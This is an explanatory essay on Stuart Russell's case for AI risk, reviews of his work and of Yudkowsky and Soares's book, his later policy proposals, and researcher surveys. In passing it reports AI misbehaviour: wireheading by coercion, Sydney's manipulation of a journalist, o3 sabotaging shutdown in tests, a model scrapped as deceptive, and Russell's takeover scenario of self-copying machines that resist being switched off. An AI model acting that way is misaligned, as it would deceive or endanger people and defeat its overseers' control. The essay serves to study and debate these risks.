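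He found the technical chapters encouraging. One idea he singled out concerns *wireheading*, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward. Suppose a robot's reward is hearing its owner say thank you. A strong enough robot could threaten the owner at gunpoint until the owner said it a million times. Russell treats the thanks only as evidence that the robot has satisfied the owner's real preferences, and thanks given at gunpoint don't provide that evidence.

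Alexander also explained a difficulty with the robot's starting beliefs. Suppose a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot whose starting beliefs didn't allow for values that depend on the day could never discover this, however much it learned. But a robot that allowed for every possibility could learn only what one person wanted at one minute of one day. Russell had written that no working system yet solved this problem, though current thinking about machine learning covered the general idea. Alexander called that assurance "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

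He was uneasy about the chapter on the misuse of AI. Deepfakes, or realistic fake videos, had existed for a couple of years, and he said the worst result so far was that teenagers had made pornography with them. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, had suggested that a fake video of the president might start a nuclear war, but he did not see why commanders would believe a video more readily than a forged memo. He thought much of the outcry over biased algorithms arose because no algorithm can satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once. He also cited studies that found social media had not increased support for right-wing populism and YouTube's recommendations did not naturally radicalise viewers. He doubted that automation was destroying jobs.

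Alexander dismissed some of Russell's examples too quickly. The people whose faces appeared in the pornographic videos were really harmed. But he had a point about the news feed, since later experiments found much smaller political effects than Russell had described. Alexander granted that a careful reader would find Russell's qualifications, but thought a less careful one would come away merely terrified.

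He worried that this might damage the larger argument. Some people reject climate science because they believe that climatologists once predicted global cooling, which was never a major scientific view. He feared that in 2040 people might dismiss warnings about superintelligence because AI scientists had once panicked about deepfakes, and that this complaint, unlike the one about global cooling, might be fair. He then partly withdrew the worry because society seldom punishes anyone for being wrong, and called Russell's approach probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides". It still gave him an "ick" reaction, but he recommended the book to the general public and to his own readers.

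### The replies to Alexander

Zack M. Davis, one of Alexander's readers, told him in a comment that he should take that reaction seriously. Alexander had treated honesty as a way to keep people's trust, but Davis thought it also mattered for the audience's sake, because readers who are given the arguments that actually convinced a writer can combine them with everything else they know and decide for themselves. Davis also posted the comment on LessWrong, and added that he did not want people to accept small distortions out of fear that the correct version might scare away powerful allies.

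At the end of his review, Alexander offered another explanation. He had come to the subject through people who liked to think up the most extreme scenario possible and back down if it proved false, while Russell came from cautious researchers who accepted new ideas only when the evidence was overwhelming. Alexander suggested that Russell might have no special gift for public relations and might just be describing how he came to believe in the danger. A LessWrong reader who had talked with Russell thought this was mostly right, and said the story in *Human Compatible* matched his own reasons for concern much better than the traditional futurist one.

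Russell's earlier writing supports the reader's view of the main argument and Davis's view of the opening example. "Of Myths and Moonshine", written five years before the book, already described the misspecified objective and the machine that protects itself to finish its task, but it did not mention news feeds. By then Russell had called superintelligence the biggest event in humanity's future, so the news feed was an illustration he added later for readers. It was also one of the claims that later evidence supported least.

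### Alexander on the 2025 book

Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic in public by the time he and Soares wrote their book. In another episode, Alexander described AI safety as a "medium-sized respectable field" with teams at the big laboratories and universities, and Yudkowsky as a Cassandra who insisted that all their clever solutions would fail (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity".

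Alexander opens his review of the 2025 book, in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), by recalling a question he asked MIRI while he was giving out grants. He asked why he should fund its loosely organised eccentrics, one of whom would not stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public, instead of groups with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton's backing. MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity".

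Alexander counted himself among the majority in AI safety, who are uncertain, put the chance of a catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent, and look for the least bad next step. They try to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI systems acquire goals, hoping to decide more when the danger is closer and clearer. He thought MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at 95 to 99 per cent. They compared his approach to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid, and wanted a ban on research into more capable AI.

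Alexander wrote that both camps said what they believed, and that each also thought its own message was better publicity. The moderates believed that caution kept them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI believed the public was tired of cautious messages and might rise up if somebody stated the case plainly. Russell's book is a good test of the moderate theory, and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides some evidence for MIRI's. According to Scene Wiki's archive of Alexander's posts, the 2025 book became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, so an alarming message evidently does not put off every respectable person.

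Reviewers were less kind about the writing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* describes the book as a chore to read rather than the wake-up call the reviewer wanted. But Yudkowsky's case was otherwise scattered through more than a million words of blog posts, and *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* says the book mostly provides the simple statement of it that the reviewer had long wanted.

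### Disagreements among the rationalists

People who share the rationalists' forums and vocabulary disagree with one another about as widely as Russell disagrees with Yudkowsky. Alexander recommended the 2025 book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its thesis and disliked the Sable story. Collier objected to this kind of support, writing that many people were tempted to welcome anything that drew attention to the danger, but that "details matter".

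Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience. But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about both the odds and the remedy. He expected many chances to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, and wanted most of the effort to go into using them. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a post on Bayesian Investor, was more hopeful still. It estimated that researchers already know well over half of the basic ideas that safety requires. It argued that they were close to being able to build corrigible machines, and that the largest remaining obstacle was observing how corrigible a given machine is.

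Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, called Yudkowsky and Soares "unreasonably overconfident" in a comment on *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending their book's title. He still expected the book to do more good than harm, but feared that many readers would reject a message so hard to justify, when a weaker one would support many of the same practical steps. Russell had chosen the weaker message on Edge, where he argued only that the risk was more than infinitesimal. That is enough to justify research on better designs but probably not bombing a data centre, for which Yudkowsky does need something close to certainty.

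## From a new design to legal limits: Russell's public statements since 2023

When Russell wrote *Human Compatible*, he could still hope that companies would adopt his design before they had very powerful systems to sell. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and within months hundreds of millions of people had used a system that was not based on his three principles. He still recommends those principles, but since 2023 he has talked mostly about law, especially what a company should have to prove before it releases a system.

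### The pause letter

In March 2023 Russell signed the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That spring he told the World Economic Forum's podcast that people who took the letter for an attempt to ban AI research had misunderstood it. He said that companies had developed a powerful technology, governments had not yet written rules for it, and the signatories wanted to let governments catch up.

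He also raised a problem that six months could not solve. Machines more capable than people would also be more powerful, and people would have to keep control of them for ever, which he called "a good trick if you can do it". He compared building such machines before solving this problem to failing to work out how to contain a nuclear reaction and deciding to generate electricity from uncontained explosions.

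Russell said he was not ready to write down five rules for governments, but he was sure that one should ban machines from impersonating people. Such a rule would outlaw fake friends and influencers who are selling something. He called it the "gateway drug" to regulation because a simple law would remind governments that they can regulate technology companies. He also thought a company whose chatbot gives patients medical advice should face penalties like those for an unlicensed doctor.

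Companies reply that it is hard to stop a model from doing such things. Russell agreed, and compared their main method, training on human ratings, to saying "Bad Dog" and hoping the dog improves. But nobody would accept that excuse from the operator of a nuclear plant that kept exploding, and he concluded that a company unable to make its system follow the rules should not release it. Much of the policy he later proposed follows from that conclusion. No leading laboratory observed the pause. The European Union needed about three years to agree its AI Act, so a six-month pause would probably have ended before any law was ready.

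### Goals learned by imitation

Language models did not fit the book's account of the danger very well. In the book, the trouble starts when people write down the wrong objective. Developers of a language model first adjust perhaps a trillion numbers until the system is good at predicting the next word, such as "birthday" after "happy", which sounds like a harmless objective.

Russell worried that training a system to predict human text could give it human goals. The system learns from text written by people who want things, such as a politician seeking office, an academic trying to seem authoritative, or someone in a chat room looking for a date. A system with something like these goals will be better at imitating the people who have them, so training may instill the goals. If a conversation then activates one, the system will choose words that advance the goal as well as words that sound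 plausible. Russell called this "a reasonable assumption", and told CNN (2023) that nobody knows whether these models reason or what goals they may have learned.

His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages urging the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him advice about rakes and went back to declaring its love. Russell thought the natural explanation was that something Roose said had activated a goal, though he acknowledged others.

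One possible explanation is that the conversation had come to read like a story about an obsessive lover, which would most likely continue with more obsession. A novelist can write a stalker's letters without wanting to stalk anyone. Similarly, a system that imitates millions of people with conflicting aims has to represent all of those aims, but it need not hold any of them for long. Whether the system is playing a role or pursuing a goal may make little difference to the person it is talking to, since an agent that steals while playing a thief has still stolen. The distinction matters more for prevention, because a role may end when the conversation changes, while a goal would carry over from one task to the next.

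Russell argues that even decent human goals would be dangerous in a machine. The machine in *Human Compatible* watches a corrupt official and works out what he wants without learning to take bribes. A machine that imitates the official instead copies his behaviour, and perhaps his desires too.

In November 2026 Russell applied this to the human survival instinct. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his argument, made at the newspaper's summit in New Delhi, that AI systems with such an instinct would have a reason to act first against people if they faced a general threat. The coffee-fetching robot in his earlier argument needed no such instinct, because it had to stay switched on to deliver the coffee. LeCun had answered that this motive would vanish after the delivery. An instinct copied from humans would remain, so the new argument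 is stronger if AI systems do acquire one.

There is little evidence for the premise. The o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in Palisade Research's tests, but it may only have been trying to finish its maths problems. That would explain why a clear instruction to put shutdown first ended such sabotage in Google DeepMind's tests.

GPT-4 itself did not frighten Russell much, since he thought language models were bad at long-term planning. He was more concerned about misuse. Someone could have a model read everything a person has posted online and write an article to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, then do the same for a million people in a morning. If it worked on one in ten, the sender could try fifty million that afternoon. Russell had called for rebuilding AI on a different foundation, but a machine that serves its user's preferences would not stop a user like this, which is one reason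 for him to turn to law.

### Before the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He valued general-purpose AI at $14 quadrillion or more, rounding up the estimate in *Human Compatible*, and described it as a magnet pulling the industry forward. He had used the figure in the book to help explain why a ban would fail, but he now gave it to the senators as a reason to distrust voluntary promises, which several AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier.

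Russell now proposed several rules. People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being, least of all an algorithm connected to nuclear weapons. Systems that break into other computers or copy themselves should trigger a kill switch, and regulators should make companies withdraw systems that break the rules. Withdrawal happens after the harm, while his later proposals would have systems tested before release.

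### The association and its red lines

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which started in 2024 with Russell as its head, gave him a platform outside his university and the AI companies. It relies on volunteers and refuses corporate donations, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the association's first public question session. In February 2025, shortly before a government summit in Paris, AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025) reported Russell's call for guarantees against mass harm.

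Deciding what such a guarantee should cover is hard. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to. An AI system can do harm in more ways than anyone could list. He therefore proposes *behavioural red lines*, a short list of things a system must never do, such as copying itself without permission, posing as a human or advising terrorists on biological weapons. A company would have to show before release that its system stays within them. The certainty required would depend on the harm. One impersonation a month might be tolerable, but he suggests that the chance of human extinction should be no more than about one in 100 million a year.

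Companies object that nobody should ask them to calculate such risks because they cannot do it. Russell answers with a story about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks about safety, the companies say they do not know how the birds work, admit that some birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and disclaim liability. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a company can test a model millions of times and count its failures. But it learns little this way about rare failures or about users who deliberately search for weaknesses, a difficulty Russell raises himself.

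If nobody can prove anything of this kind about a network with trillions of parameters, a strict rule would keep today's models off the market. Russell seems to accept this, since he suggested that training a giant black box may not be a workable way to build AI. His legal and technical proposals therefore support each other, because a government that insisted on proof would give companies a reason to build the kind of machine he recommends.

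He also wants companies to be liable for harm. A company that must pay for accidents buys insurance, and insurers demand safety procedures before they will cover it. When early household wiring was causing fires, American insurers set up a testing laboratory, now called UL, which helped electricity spread. He cites Boeing's 737 Max 8 as a warning. By his account the company got round proper certification, two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost about $80 billion. Liability works for harms of that size, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and nothing to prevent one that leaves nobody to sue, so he needs the test before release as well.

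### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025 Russell was one of about 800 people who signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. He told Handelsblatt that the signatories were not demanding a ban, only saying that such systems must wait until those conditions hold. He had defended the 2023 letter in much the same way.

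That is a ban only if no one can ever meet the conditions, and Russell thinks someone can. A company with impatient investors would see little difference between a ban and these conditions. The statement also went well beyond the letter, because it set no end date and required public consent even for a machine that experts had proved safe.

In Human Compatible, Russell thought a ban would fail partly because the benefits were so large. But he has since told Handelsblatt that many of the promised benefits do not need general-purpose AI. His example was the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, which are specialised programs that owe little to language models.

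### "Russian roulette"

Towards the end of 2025 Russell began to speak more harshly about the people running AI companies. He told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that they were "playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission". News stories such as *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) brought the charge to many more readers in February 2026, around an AI summit in New Delhi. The chance of being shot in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 17 per cent, which is within the 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe that some company heads have estimated.

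Russell describes these executives more sympathetically than the phrase suggests. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, the journalist Whitworth reports Russell's conversation with one of them, whom Russell would not name. The executive saw the competition as an arms race that no company could leave, because anyone who slowed down would be replaced. He thought only governments could stop it, and he did not expect them to act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell told NDTV, in *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, that others had said similar things in private. He urged governments to "pull the brakes", as Forster (2026) puts it in *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

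Nobody outside those conversations can check what the executives said, and their remarks are convenient for them because they can share the worry and carry on. Still, the remarks have changed what Russell expects from a warning. In 2020 he told Pinker that early warnings would probably be enough. Five years later he was passing on the view that a Chernobyl-scale disaster might be the best hope. The examples he gave Whitworth were a trading attack that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications, a war started by manipulating opinion, and a small engineered pandemic.

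Russell argued that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes present AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". His arithmetic is loose, since a 10 per cent chance is ten million times one in 100 million, and his multiple fits only if the risk is spread over a decade or more. The executives' percentages are also guesses, but even if they were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above the limit he proposes.

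Whitworth had also interviewed Russell in 2021 and asked how worried he was. Russell said his worry was not a "visceral fear" and compared it to how he felt about climate change. When Whitworth asked again four years later, Russell said, "It feels quite a lot closer."

Russell was afraid even though the chatbots did not impress him. In the same interview he said that language models had perhaps reached a plateau because developers had used up all the good text, and he called some student essays that he thought AI had written "word salad". He put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75 per cent. In the other 25 per cent, he told Handelsblatt, the missing breakthroughs would come in time and companies would have systems more powerful than people with no means of controlling them. He has underestimated these models before, and the plateau he suspected did not come, which makes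 his case for rules more urgent.

### The extinction warning of June 2026

Russell dropped most of these qualifications in an interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel. A German financial site ran the story as *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) ("AI expert Russell warns of humanity's extinction"), and osna.fm's *AI Apocalypse Warning* gives a fuller account in English. Russell said that people were losing control of the technology and ignoring every alarm, and that there were only three possible futures: safe AI, no AI, or extinction.

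In the book he had declined to describe a takeover, but now he described one. The machines would foresee that people might try to switch them off. They would copy themselves in great numbers and influence billions of people online at the same time, whereas Hitler, he said, had only one microphone. The machines could then reach the physical world through robots, semi-autonomous weapons and biological laboratories. The comparison with Hitler shows how many people such a system could reach, but the small effects in the news-feed experiments suggest that reaching people is not the same as persuading them. Those experiments did not, however, involve a machine that argues with each person individually.

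Russell wanted laws immediately and a pause in development while researchers built the safeguards, which he thought could take up to a decade. The 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause.

### Regretting "alignment"

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, he expressed regret about the word "alignment". He had begun speaking of value alignment in 2014, the year of "Of Myths and Moonshine".

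InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, explains why. Russell thinks the word "alignment" has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly, knows exactly what they want and helps them get it, which he considers unattainable. A laboratory robot that can only roll about the building can safely take an order to go to the lift, because its owners can foresee nearly everything it might do. In the outside world, there are too many consequences for anyone to write down the right goal in advance. He also rejects the idea that engineers can align a machine once and then leave it to run.

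Perfect agreement is also the wrong target within Russell's own theory, which keeps the machine under control by making it unsure what people want. Since it will never know this completely, he wants it to stay uncertain and keep learning. He repeated this advice a month later in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR. At the association's question session in January, he also had to explain that he did not want to program one set of values into every machine, another misunderstanding that the word "alignment" can cause.

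This bears on the objection known as fully updated deference, which holds that a machine will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. A machine that can never learn everything will always have some doubt, but a little doubt may not be enough to keep it deferring, as the hotel example showed. A machine with a badly designed starting point could still become confident of something false. Russell's change of vocabulary corrects a common misreading of his proposal but does not answer the hardest objection to it.

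Russell also criticised the call by Anthropic's leaders to slow development, and said governments should instead require a certificate before any model goes on sale, as they do for airliners. This seems to conflict with the pause he had asked for in June. The two positions are consistent if he objects to slowing down without a standard to meet, since slower development could still produce an unsafe machine. If nobody could yet earn a certificate, the requirement would also act as a pause until somebody did.

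### Open-weight models and locks in chips

Certification works on companies that a government can find. In November Russell told ERR that *open-weight* models, whose makers publish the trained numbers so that anyone can run and change them, could within a year be so dangerous that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises the interview. Users can remove the safeguards and ask for help with biological weapons, and nobody can recall copies that people already have.

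Russell proposes putting the control in hardware, because anyone can copy a program for free and publish it anonymously, while making advanced chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of engineers. He wants chips that check a program before running it, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. A developer would attach a proof that the program has certain safety properties, and the chip would not run any program without a valid proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, and no central authority would have to approve each program. Russell has discussed the idea with chip designers and security experts, and describes them as reasonably optimistic.

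The plan has two large gaps. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for language models, and the chips already in data centres and homes have no lock. If open-weight models become as dangerous within a year as he expects, new chips will arrive too late to stop the first of them. He also wants AI agents to have a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, delete or escape by copying itself, though he admits this would be difficult to build. Later in November, *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already crossed the line he was warning about.

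### How close he has come to the rationalists

Russell now sounds much more like Yudkowsky than he did in 2019. Scott Alexander had admired *Human Compatible* for not sounding weird, but Russell later told Whitworth that a superintelligence might suck the heat out of the atmosphere and freeze everyone in twenty minutes. He compares building one to putting the whole world on an untested aeroplane that never lands, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument that people will get no second attempt.

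Russell has changed his argument as well as his tone. He used to trace the danger to objectives that people chose badly. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he now also fears goals that nobody chose in systems that nobody understands. They still disagree about where those goals come from. Researchers know roughly what to look for if machines copy human motives, such as ambition or a wish to survive, but not if training produces motives as unpredictable as the human taste for sucralose.

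Russell and Yudkowsky both now want to stop work on superintelligence until someone can make it safe, and both would use chips to enforce the rules. Yudkowsky would limit how many chips anyone may use for training, whereas Russell would require a certificate when a company wants to release a model. Yudkowsky's limit would also cover a system that escapes from a laboratory before release, which Russell's certificate might not. Russell has asked for a halt of up to ten years, while Yudkowsky thought the safety work could take thirty or more. Russell has not proposed anything like the airstrikes that Yudkowsky would accept against a country that refused to stop.

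Russell still gives no probability of extinction, though he quotes other people's figures. He says that losing control is highly likely if companies build superintelligence without understanding it or being able to guarantee its safety. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds it with present methods. Russell told Whitworth that they "see no way to make an AI system that is both superintelligent and safe". This overstates how much they differ from him, because Yudkowsky has said that survival is possible in principle with new science and a different kind of system. Russell believes assistance games are the beginning of that science, though he calls the path long, narrow and difficult, and says that nobody is following it.

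## Whether Russell made concern about AI respectable

After Bill Gates said he was worried about superintelligence, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) mockingly welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and described the general obsession with the subject as getting "bigger, and dumber". In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that autumn the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

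One explanation for the change is that Russell was a respected figure, and his advocacy did more than events or other advocates to move AI risk from the fringe into accepted opinion. Scott Alexander made a similar point when his Slate Star Codex review pictured Russell "on his cathedra as top AI scientist". A concern is respectable if an AI researcher can call it a serious problem and keep the esteem of colleagues who disagree, even if it is not widely shared.

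If Russell made concern about AI respectable, researchers' opinions should have shifted after he began campaigning in 2014 but before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, since a later shift could be a response to better AI. People who changed their minds should name him as the reason, and readers should find the argument more convincing from him than from others.

### One paragraph, three surveys

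The best evidence on timing comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues there asked machine learning researchers about the same argument by Russell. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) quotes an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", introduced as Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. The excerpt covers the mismatch between a machine's utility function and human values, self-preservation and neglected variables, and ends with King Midas. Respondents said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on today, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI.

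*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. The team wrote to 1,634 of them, and 352 replied. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a repeat with authors from the same two conferences. That survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares all three surveys.

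| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June | June to August | October |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Call Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Call it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
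| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, wrote that she had run a fourth round in 2024 and that its results were coming soon.

Russell's argument was already fairly respectable in 2016, three years before his book, when 70 per cent of respondents to the first survey called the problem at least moderately important. In 2022, 82 per cent did. Discussing the 2016 results the following year, AI Impacts noted that people already thought AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers, but that it had been hard to tell whether they were hearing a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". The results suggested that the concern was widely shared.

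Far fewer researchers wanted to work on the problem. In 2016, 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only 8 per cent thought it more valuable. By 2022 the figures were 40 and 27 per cent. Writing about the 2016 results on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander compared these researchers to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries. Alexander, who disclosed that he was dating Grace, guessed that support for more safety research might pass 50 per cent in the next survey, and it easily did.

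### Who answered

All three response rates are low, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers complaints that the earlier rounds had too few respondents to represent the field and that the researchers belonged to the effective altruism movement. Grace conceded that the second complaint was hard to prevent. The team also had some connection with Russell. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2016 survey, wrote the reply to Etzioni with Russell that year, and Open Philanthropy, which had recommended the grant for Russell's centre, helped to fund the 2023 round.

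In defence of the survey, Grace points out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the team paid people to take part. The questions did not mention human extinction until the third page, and 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power was still 5 per cent, so committed campaigners cannot explain that number. Senior researchers, those with more than 1,000 citations, were only about two thirds as likely to take part, but seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was.

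These checks are less informative about Russell's paragraph, because respondents read his name above it. Some may have rated the problem as important because they respected him. That would be a small sign that his standing mattered, but AI Impacts did not show a comparison group the same paragraph without his name.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The 19-point rise came between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Each question about safety went to only part of the sample. On the related question of how much society should prioritise safety research, 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If similar numbers answered the question about Russell, chance would be unlikely to explain the rise but could easily explain the 4-point drop in 2023.

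The last row of the table gives researchers' estimates of when machines would beat people at everything. Between 2016 and 2022 the estimated date moved by only one year, yet many more researchers came to think Russell's problem very important. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 13 years earlier, but the rating of his problem did not rise. If researchers had taken the argument seriously because the machines suddenly seemed close, the rating should have risen in 2023. The pattern fits better with arguments spreading through the field during the years when Russell published his book, gave his lectures and trained students.

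Other people were also making the case for AI safety in those years. In June 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented the subject as a list of practical faults in learning systems. OpenAI and DeepMind hired safety teams. Language models began to produce insults and falsehoods that nobody had asked for, which gave every researcher an example of a system that does what its training rewards instead of what its makers want. The surveys cannot show how much of the 19-point rise over six years came from Russell and how much from these other causes.

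The respondents had also changed, since the pool of authors at the two conferences had grown several times over and many of those surveyed in 2022 had entered the field after "Of Myths and Moonshine". Any shift in opinion could therefore come from newcomers with different views as well as from people changing their minds. AI Impacts also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, which is how to separate the two, but its summary of the 2022 results gives only the overall figures.

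The first survey also came too late to serve as a baseline, since by May 2016 Russell had been campaigning for two years and thousands of researchers had signed his open letter. The closest substitute is the survey of highly cited AI researchers that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. Its respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, as Slate Star Codex reported. The median in 2016 was 5 per cent. Averages on such questions are usually higher than medians, because a few very worried people pull them up, so the two groups probably had similar views. Two years of articles and open letters do not seem to have made the leading researchers more pessimistic.

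The median probability that surveyed AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023, though a 2019 survey with slightly different wording found 2 per cent. The average fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The inclusion of more conferences does not explain the fall, since researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. Researchers came to treat the problem as more important without thinking catastrophe more likely. This is roughly what one would expect if the subject had become respectable and little else had changed.

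Concern about AI became only partly respectable. In 2023, 55 per cent of researchers surveyed thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59 per cent the year before. Many researchers evidently accepted that Russell's problem was real but still thought most people who worried about AI were confused.

Researchers may also have accepted only part of Russell's argument. In the 2023 survey, they estimated how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the typical respondent thought less likely than not. More of the field had accepted his point about misspecified objectives than his point about instrumental convergence, the source of most of the danger in his account.

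### Which texts researchers liked

Vael Gates and Collin Burns's *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot study with about 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine learning conferences. Each participant read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

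"Of Myths and Moonshine" came fifth. The favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, followed by a talk by Gates, an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman and one by John Schulman of OpenAI. Paul Christiano's talk on alignment research came after Russell's piece. Ajeya Cotra's essay on how deep learning might produce dangerous systems and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, although both were popular among effective altruists. On agreement alone, Russell did about as well as Bowman, Schulman and Gates.

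Participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and asked for realism and empirical evidence. Much of this supports the idea behind Russell's campaign, since researchers do listen more readily to other researchers, and the text they liked least dealt most directly with extinction. But Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were insiders too, and their material about current machine learning all scored at least as well as Russell's. Being an insider seems to have helped, but there was no visible further benefit from having co-written the textbook.

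The study is far too small to settle much. The two best-liked texts had average ratings of 5.7 and 5.4, and a commenter on the post calculated that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Everyone read the texts in the same order, beginning with Russell and Bowman, and one of the organisers had made the text that came second. Russell's piece was a short reply to someone else's essay and was already about eight years old.

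More importantly, participants knew who had written each text, and no two texts made the same argument under different names. A proper test of whether the messenger matters would show one group Russell's paragraph with his name on it, and other groups the same paragraph under the name of Yudkowsky, a company head or nobody at all. It would also measure opinions before and after reading, since, as another commenter pointed out, the ratings do not measure how far any text changed readers' views of the risk.

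### Pearl and Bengio

The most direct testimony for Russell's influence comes from Judea Pearl, whose endorsement of *Human Compatible* set Russell apart from outside alarmists. Pearl wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. He had presumably heard the outsiders' warnings without being persuaded, so his change of mind fits the claim that Russell made concern about AI respectable.

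Publishers collect endorsements from sympathetic readers and print the warmest. Several of the others came from people who were already worried about AI. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who welcomed the book from "a respected leading authority", and Jaan Tallinn, who praised Russell as a prominent AI researcher, had both helped to found the Cambridge centre for existential risk years earlier. They valued Russell for his ability to reach people they could not. Pearl's statement is evidence that one of the field's leading researchers changed his mind, but that is too little to generalise to the thousands of authors in the surveys.

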